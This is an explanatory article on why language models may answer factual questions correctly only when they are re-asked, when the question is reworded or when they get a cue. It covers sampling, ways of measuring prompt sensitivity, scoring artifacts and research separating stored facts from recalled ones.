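# Why a language model may answer only when asked again or given a cue

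## What can change when a model is asked again

A large language model produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its answers to factual questions are often erratic. It may get a question wrong, or reply that it does not know, and then give the right answer when the user repeats the question, rewords it or adds a hint. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity when a model's answers change with the wording of a request even though the meaning stays the same. The behavior is puzzling in models that work without tools, since a model with web search can look the answer up.

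The English rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show how odd the failures can look. A model may correctly name the Boardwalk as the place where Oasis first played, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

### From prompt to answer

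Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this loop with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is the likely first token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is the likely second.

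How the software picks the token matters a great deal here. It can always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. More often it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides each score $u_i$ by the temperature before it computes the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

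Jurafsky and Martin show the effect of temperature on four candidate tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The top token's probability rises to 59% at 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1, where the second token gets almost all of the rest. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal.

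Suppose the four candidates are the opening tokens of four band names, and Oasis, the correct answer, is the runner-up. Greedy decoding produces the same wrong band however often the user asks. At temperature 1 the model answers "Oasis" a third of the time, so a user who asks twice has a 22% chance (0.67 × 0.33) of seeing a wrong answer and then the right one. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 86%. Researchers call this chance pass@5. In general, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$ when the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$. If Oasis were the top candidate instead, at 44%, greedy decoding would be right every time, but sampling would still be wrong 56% of the time.

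In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which a Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling at the same moment. When the company rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts were the same.

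Rounding differences this small can change a choice only if it was already close. They also slightly shift the probabilities from which a model samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these shifts hardly matter for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the runner-up in the example.

Many users cannot choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. OpenAI's model accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. Each time these users repeat a question, the model samples its answer again.

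### What is in the weights and what is in the prompt

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any prompt. In the longest stage of training, software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later stages adjust them so that the model follows instructions and favours the kinds of response that people rated highly. After training, the weights stay the same. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the activations, which are the temporary numbers the network computes to produce its output, but not the weights.

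A model that fails to answer a question and then succeeds a minute later has learned nothing lasting in between. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can use from its weights alone. If the user pastes in an article about the Boardwalk and the model then names Oasis, the answer came from the prompt and shows little about the weights.

The user does not see the whole prompt. Providers usually put a system prompt before the user's words to set the model's role and tone. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is about 1,700 words long. Two people who type the same question into two products built on the same model may therefore give it quite different inputs.

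Thinking, the text a model generates for itself before its final answer, complicates the division further. Each generated token joins the context, so the model answers from a longer text than the user supplied. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with thinking switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. It found that thinking helps with simple factual questions in two separate ways.

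One thing that can change is the amount of computation, since each additional token gives the network another pass before it answers. Researchers replaced the thinking of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with no thinking, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler never did as well as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

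Gekhman and colleagues illustrate how the content of thinking can help with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model named the wrong man with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then took the facts from that list, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into an ordinary prompt. With thinking off, the model now answered correctly. Filler text of similar length did not have this effect. In a case like this, the facts the model writes while thinking serve as a hint.

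### Six ways of asking again

"I asked again and it got it right" can describe several events, which differ in what the model receives the second time. In the table, the first question was "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", except in the row on cues, where it was the question about the Boardwalk.

| Second attempt | Example | What is different in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | The same words in a new conversation | Nothing |
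| Rewording | "At which venue did Oasis make their live debut?" | The tokens of the question; the meaning and the right answer are the same |
| Reversing | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | The band and the club have traded places, and the right answer is a different one |
| Follow-up | "Are you sure?" | The first question and the first answer are now in the prompt, along with the new remark |
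| Cue | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The name begins with O." | Information that the first question lacked |
| Thinking on | The same words, with thinking enabled | The switch itself, and then all the text generated before the answer |

Only re-asking leaves the input unchanged, provided the system prompt is also the same. Any difference between the two answers then comes from sampling or rounding, so re-asking is the natural baseline for the other five. If a reworded question succeeds where the original failed, the cause may be the new wording or just chance, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each version.

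*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives an idea of how much changing the prompt adds to the variation between runs. At temperature 0, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced about 24 distinct texts per 100 runs when the prompt was repeated exactly, and 57 when it was changed slightly. For a small Llama model, the numbers were 9 and 27. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text whether or not the prompt changed. These figures count all differences, including harmless ones in phrasing, so they don't measure how often a wrong answer becomes a right one.

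Unlike rewording, reversing a question changes which item is the answer. Calderon and colleagues call a question direct when its answer is the item that comes later in the source text, and reverse when its answer is the item that comes first. In a text that reads "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the club is the answer to the direct question and the band is the answer to the reverse one. Models tend to do worse on the reverse question, a pattern known as the reversal curse. The reverse question can also have more possible answers. A band has one first gig, but a club may host the first gigs of dozens of bands, so the question has to specify a *famous* band. Calderon and colleagues had the same difficulty with a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, where many films premiered, so they added the director's name to the reverse question. The added detail makes the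 question fair, but it also gives the model another clue.

A follow-up is probably what most people mean by asking again, and it is the hardest of the six to interpret. Suppose the model has answered the question about the Boardwalk with "Joy Division" and the user writes "Are you sure?". The wrong answer is now part of the text that the model continues, which could make the model more likely to repeat it. But the user's doubt also suggests that the answer may be wrong, and a flat "No, that's wrong" rules it out. Both replies give the model evidence about the answer, even though neither mentions Oasis or Manchester. Products differ in what else they keep from the first attempt. In the example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, earlier questions and answers carry over to the next turn, but the thinking behind them does not. However, a user of OpenAI's developer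 forum found that GPT-5.4 accepted a setting for keeping the thinking from all turns, while GPT-5.2 rejected it.

A cue is usually defined as something that makes the answer more likely without stating it, but cues vary widely in how much they give away. "It is a Manchester band" leaves many possible answers. "The band later recorded 'Wonderwall'" would let a model name the band without any information about the Boardwalk, so a correct answer would not show whether the model had stored the fact in question.

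The amount of thinking can also vary. OpenAI offers effort levels that range, depending on the model, from none to max. Calderon and colleagues use the Oasis question to separate three things that thinking might do. It might make the answers more varied, so that a model that was wrong eight times out of eight is now right twice. It might let the model infer that the Boardwalk is a good guess, because Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that put on new bands. Or it might bring up details of the band's early history that make the stored name of the club easy to recall. A user who tried once with thinking off and once with it on could not tell which of the three had happened.

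### Words borrowed from the study of memory

Much of the research on this subject uses terms from the psychology of human memory. Encoding means that a fact is present in the model's weights. Researchers usually test for it by checking whether the model can reproduce the fact in a setting like its training text, such as an encyclopedia paragraph about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) defines recall as retrieving an encoded fact without outside cues. Recognition is picking out the right answer from several options, as in a multiple-choice question that lists Oasis with three other bands.

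Psychologists also distinguish a memory's availability from its accessibility. A memory is available if the person has it at all, and accessible if the person can bring it to mind under present conditions. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is confident of knowing a name but cannot produce it at that moment. Calderon and colleagues use "availability" in another sense, to mean the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is correct.

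### Three accounts

Whether this vocabulary fits is part of the dispute. Researchers explain the success of a second attempt in three main ways.

**The answer is stored but not retrieved.** The model's weights contain the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but some prompts don't elicit it. A new wording, a cue or some thinking lets the model retrieve it.

**The answer comes from the prompt and the weights together.** The weights contain only tendencies to produce certain text after certain other text, not finished answers. A different prompt causes a different computation, which creates the answer.

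The model is predicting text. "Oasis" is one of many possible continuations, and changes in the prompt make it more or less probable. Calling this remembering or forgetting is misleading because the comparison with a human mind does not explain why the probability changed.

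## How sensitivity to wording is measured

To measure how much wording affects a model's answers, researchers usually start from a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. They put each question to the model in several forms with the same meaning and compare the results. In many studies, the question stays fixed and only the template changes. The template is the text around the question, such as an instruction to pick the best option, the labels on the options, or the punctuation after the word "Answer". Fewer studies change the question itself, for example by rewording "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

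### The gap between the best and the worst prompt

The simplest measure is the difference between a model's accuracy with the best prompt and its accuracy with the worst. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, called this difference the spread. If $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are formats with the same meaning, and $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark $D$ with format $p_i$, then

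$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measures how much a model's accuracy changes when only details that a human reader would ignore are varied, such as capital letters, spaces, line breaks, colons and the style of numbering. The models were mostly Llama 2 and Falcon, and each of the 53 tasks required a choice from a fixed set of answers. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights.

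In one task, a model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a short passage was about. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons must have led the model to choose wrong options.

There are too many possible formats to test each one in full. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, tries formats on small batches of questions and then concentrates on the most promising ones. It uses half of its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats, it found a median spread of 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for the largest Llama 2, although the researchers had to score the two models differently.

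The spread has two weaknesses: it grows with the number of formats tried, and it depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. Still, measuring it revealed that the choice of format can change which model scores higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points, a different format made it lose by at least two points 14% of the time.

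Two studies from 2024 tested paraphrases instead of formatting. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million instances, according to Sadrieh's summary in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Different paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues recommended averaging over many prompts to judge a model's robustness, and comparing models' scores on their best prompts when choosing one for a particular product.

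Cao and colleagues, whose results Sadrieh also summarizes, found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored only 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best. The 70-billion-parameter version had a higher average score than the 7-billion version, but its scores also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

### Flips that the average hides

Because the spread compares averages, it can miss changes in the answers to individual questions. Suppose that researchers put four questions to two models, using the same three wordings for each:

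| | Model A, wording 1 | Model A, wording 2 | Model A, wording 3 | Model B, wording 1 | Model B, wording 2 | Model B, wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
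| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models score 50% with every wording, so both have a spread of zero. But model B's result on every question changes with the wording. A user who tried all three wordings would get at least one correct answer to all four questions from model B, but to only two from model A.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed a measure called PromptSensiScore to catch this. For a single question, it takes every possible pair of prompts and asks how often the two results differ:

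$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $Y(p)$ is 1 if the model answers correctly with prompt $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $n$ prompts. PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all questions.

Three wordings make three pairs. Model A's results never differ, so its score is 0. For model B, one wording always disagrees with the other two, so two of the three pairs differ. Each question therefore has $S = 2/3$, and the model's PromptSensiScore is 0.67, the highest possible with three wordings. *ProSA* uses 12 prompts, which make 66 pairs. If one result differs from the other 11, $S$ is 11/66, or 0.17. If the results split evenly, $S$ is 36/66, or 0.55. Zhuo and colleagues regard an average below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness.

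They tested eight open models on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding so that random sampling could not cause the flips. Models were less sensitive to wording when they gave the correct answer a higher probability, as one would expect if small prompt changes, much like rounding differences, mostly change the answer when the choice was already close. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) derives a mathematical limit on how far a rewording can shift these probabilities, and the limit correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore.

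Sadrieh found in four models that a single template was rarely the best, or the worst, for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the particular combination of template and question, and on some tasks the figure was above 70%. Finding one good prompt and using it for every question therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a template that corrects the answer to one question can make the answer to another wrong, much as wording 2 does for model B.

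### Measuring without an answer key

A software developer often wants to know whether a model is steady without having the right answers to hand. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure for tasks in which the model sorts each text into one of $C$ classes. They used 30 versions of the instruction and averaged the probability that the model gave to each class. If $p(y \mid x)$ is this average for text $x$ and class $y$, the sensitivity is

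$$S(x) = -\frac{\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)}{\ln C}$$

The numerator is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, and dividing by $\ln C$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is 0 if every instruction leads to the same class, and 1 if all classes come up equally often. With six classes, an even split between two of them gives $\ln 2 / \ln 6$, or 0.39. A model that always picks the same wrong class also scores 0, so sensitivity does not measure accuracy.

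Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts $x$ and $x'$ that belong in the same class:

$$\text{consistency}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')|$$

If a model puts one text in the right class 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and its mistakes always fall in the same wrong class, the consistency is 0.6. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, and a better instruction may fix them all. Low consistency means the mistakes differ from text to text, so the fault may lie with the model rather than the prompt.

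One of the tasks was to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. Llama 3 put "When is the summer solstice?" in the correct class, Number, with only 13 of the 30 instructions. The instructions had not said whether dates count as numbers. When Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that they do, the model classified the question correctly with all 30. Some sensitivity to wording therefore comes from an unclear task, not from an inability to produce a fact. The added sentence helped less with a question about when John F. Kennedy became president, raising the number of correct results from 10 to 15.

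### Instability behind an unchanged answer

A model can also give the same answer to two prompts while its response to the question's individual words changes considerably. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They hid every possible combination of the question's words from the model and each time recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, $v = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer.

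From these scores they calculated interactions. The interaction of a set of words $S$ is the part of the score that appears only when all of those words are visible:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

In this formula, $x_{S'}$ is the question with only the words in $S'$ showing. For two words, the interaction is the score with both words, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither. The researchers give the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

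In one test, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing the label "Answers" to "ANSWERS" changed its answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so a combination of words that had favored the right answer now counted slightly against it.

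Qin and colleagues turned such comparisons into a metric called Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS. After rescaling the interactions and discarding the weak ones, they averaged the following quantity over the remaining interactions, over all the questions and over pairs of templates $T$ and $\hat{T}$:

$$\frac{|I_S(T) - I_S(\hat{T})|}{\frac{1}{2}\left(|I_S(T)| + |I_S(\hat{T})|\right)}$$

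An interaction that stays the same adds 0, one that doubles adds 0.67, and one that changes sign adds 2, the maximum. With templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators, IPS was above the midpoint of 1 for all 50 open models tested, ranging from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

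Four factors reduced sensitivity:

- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all the models with extra training on instructions or conversations had lower IPS than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models had lower IPS than smaller ones.
- **Dense design.** Dense models use all their weights for every token. They had lower IPS than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network at a time. The researchers' explanation is that a small change to the prompt can send the text through different parts.
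- **Examples in the prompt.** Adding solved examples lowered IPS, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference.

All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words, which were the least stable to begin with, barely improved.

The formula for interactions breaks down the output of any function exactly, so the proven exact fit is no evidence that the network works with these combinations. Stronger evidence is that the strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions nearly reproduce the whole score. The method also relies on sentences with missing words, which may be unlike most of what the model has read. IPS broadly agrees with a simpler measure that compares final answers, since models with lower IPS more often gave the same answer under different templates.

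The result on model size is less certain than the other three. Zhuo and colleagues found similar sensitivity in three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes, and Cao and colleagues found slightly more variation in the larger Llama 2.

### What newer models do

*POSIX* (2024), which proposes another index, pointed out that companies often announce models without any analysis of prompt sensitivity, so outside researchers have to measure it. The most useful recent figures come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 alongside open Llama and Qwen models. It changed the prompts in four ways: damaging the words with typos, extra spaces or words run together; adding characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end; adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrasing.

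The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the most harmful change of each kind. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Extra characters | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
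| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging words lowered every model's accuracy, including that of the two commercial ones. Paraphrase, the closest of the four to what people do when they ask again, had little effect on average accuracy except in GPT-5. This result is somewhat doubtful because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier. But Calderon and colleagues also found no clear effect of phrasing in WikiProfile, their set of factual questions. GPT-5 ran with almost no thinking, so it might do better in ordinary use, but thinking is unlikely to remove the problem. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude reason step by step, the drop caused by typos and similar changes shrank only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

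They also measured how far the results on individual questions varied. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance in a question's result across prompts, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$'s share of the total variance. In the four-question example, both models have a total variance of 0.25. All of model A's variance is between questions, so its brittleness is 0. For model B, 0.222 is within questions and only 0.028 is between them, so its brittleness is 89%.

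Among the real models, brittleness was about half for most of the open ones and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so variation that would have occurred even with an unchanged prompt is counted as sensitivity. The drops in the table may also be somewhat too large, because the change that looks most harmful out of several tends to look that way partly by chance.

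Rankings still change as easily as they did in the older studies. A single change to the prompts reordered the six open models in 63% of cases.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when their style changed. The stable prompts tended to use the subject's technical terms and state plainly what the model should do. Part of the link between score and stability may be arithmetic, since an average score close to 100% leaves little room for variation.

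### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

All the measures of accuracy depend on a person or a program judging whether an answer is right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude methods of judging answers.

In rigid answer matching, a program compares the model's reply with a fixed string or looks for the answer in a fixed place. One such program gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". In likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and ignores what the model would write. This can go wrong when a template asks for a reply in a particular form. One template in the study asks for a sentence starting "I have chosen option". A model that follows the instruction should give a high probability to "I" as its first token, and the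 relative probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may mean very little.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. The judge made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also changed less between templates. The average correlation between rankings, which is 1 if the order never changes, rose from 0.30 under likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

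On mathematics problems, a matching program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, which suggests that the instability comes from rigid matching, not from automatic scoring in general. The judge also made older models look steadier. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, so progress in the models cannot be the whole explanation for the steadier results.

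The objection applies to the early work on formats. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for most of their results and exact matching of the start of the reply for others. A single small change of format shifted accuracy by five points or more in 24% of cases under exact matching, but in only 11% under likelihood scoring. Some of the large spreads they reported might have been smaller under more lenient scoring.

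But the objection does not rule out that rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers an individual question correctly. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, with one answer for each of the 12 templates. The verdict varied across templates for 27% of the questions. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, 32% on the mathematics problems and 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which a model may often be guessing.

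Hua and colleagues take the 73% agreement as a sign that templates hardly matter. That is reasonable for comparing average scores, but someone asking a single question has more cause for concern. Model B in the example keeps the same average even though individual answers flip, because the flips from right to wrong cancel those from wrong to right.

The benchmark closest to the question about Oasis is SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Its templates didn't change the question itself and at most added a sentence before it, such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." Still, for 12% of the questions, whether the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was marked correct depended on the template. That share was probably higher among the questions the model answered correctly at least once, because the other 88% include any it got wrong all 12 times.

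Some large effects on average accuracy also remain when answers are scored carefully. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 prompts on ten models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos, and found differences in accuracy of up to 15%. They checked their scoring program by hand for two of the models and confirmed that it identified the chosen option correctly more than 99% of the time. However, some of their prompts did more than reword the request. One told the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes, and following that instruction would lower its accuracy.

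The human marking cannot establish whether the wording caused each flip. Greedy decoding removed the random draws that pass@k measures, but small rounding differences between runs may have remained. Hua and colleagues collected only one answer per template, so some of the 27% might have flipped even if the prompt had stayed the same.

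## The view that the answer is stored but not reached

Calderon and colleagues have made the most detailed case that a model often has the answer in its weights when it gets a question wrong. The title of their study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, names the two kinds of failure they wanted to tell apart. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but cannot produce when asked. An ordinary benchmark counts both as wrong answers.

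### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts with ten tasks for each. They started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, because companies are likely to train their models on Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other details that it rated as hard to guess from the preceding text. It then wrote the questions and, using Google Search, discarded those with more than one right answer. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts that all four of the strongest models had trouble with, and removed 43.

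One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

| Tasks | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two priming tasks | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name; or the same text with its last sentence turned into a question | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | Which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others, asked once in the article's words and once in everyday language | Bobby Paterson |
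| Two reverse questions | Which band Paterson formed with the three others, asked in the same two styles | Love and Money |
| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions again, each with four options | As above |

The researchers gave these tasks to 13 models, with thinking on and off, and collected eight answers to each at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked the answers. On a sample of about 4,000, it agreed with GPT-5's marking 98% of the time. If $c_q$ of the answers to task $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

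$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Partly correct and evasive answers, which were rare, do not count. A model passes a task if its grade is above a threshold $\tau$, which is normally 0.5. Two definitions follow, where $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of priming tasks for fact $f$ and $Q_f$ is the set of four open questions:

$$\text{the model encodes } f \text{ if } \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > \tau$$

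$$\text{the model knows } f \text{ if } \forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > \tau$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one priming task, and knows it if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the definition of knowing stricter. They reason that a single success in the original context is enough to show that a fact is there, but that a model that really knows the fact should also answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. They kept thinking off during the priming tasks so that the model could not work out the answer in writing.

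Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it, even with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking on.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails both priming tasks but knows the fact with thinking on, perhaps because it worked out or guessed the answer from related facts.

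### Nearly full shelves

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the 13 models. The number after each Gemma model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
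| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. By this measure, most of the facts these models get wrong are ones they have encoded.

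As the Gemma 3 models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to about a third and stay there. A model that encodes more facts has more facts that it can fail to recall, so a fairer measure is the share of encoded facts that it recalls directly. That share rises from 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues' figures therefore suggest that recall improves with size, though it remains poor. They conclude instead that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at reaching what it stores.

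The study also found that Gemini 3 Pro's rare and popular facts differed more in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Researchers usually attribute errors on rare facts to a failure to memorize them. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes giving models documents to read, attributes such errors to limited memorization, and according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), rare facts often take disproportionately more data to learn. This explanation still seems to hold for the smaller Gemma models, where the gap in encoding was much wider.

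Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and by 11 for popular ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly recall, and only 5–20% of those they did not encode. In most of these models, it also made correct answers more consistent, raising the number of questions that they got right nearly every time. If thinking mainly produced lucky guesses, it should have made answers more varied. The Gemma models, which were not specially trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that trained thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has stored.

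### The reversal curse

The study's most interesting argument, and the one with the longest history, comes from reverse questions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, which all put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others.

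When a question followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 gave the right description for 50% of the names and the right name for 97% of the descriptions. When the order was reversed, its accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%. The correct name was also no more probable than a name picked at random from the set, so repeated sampling wouldn't have helped. But a model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt, so the difficulty is confined to facts in the weights.

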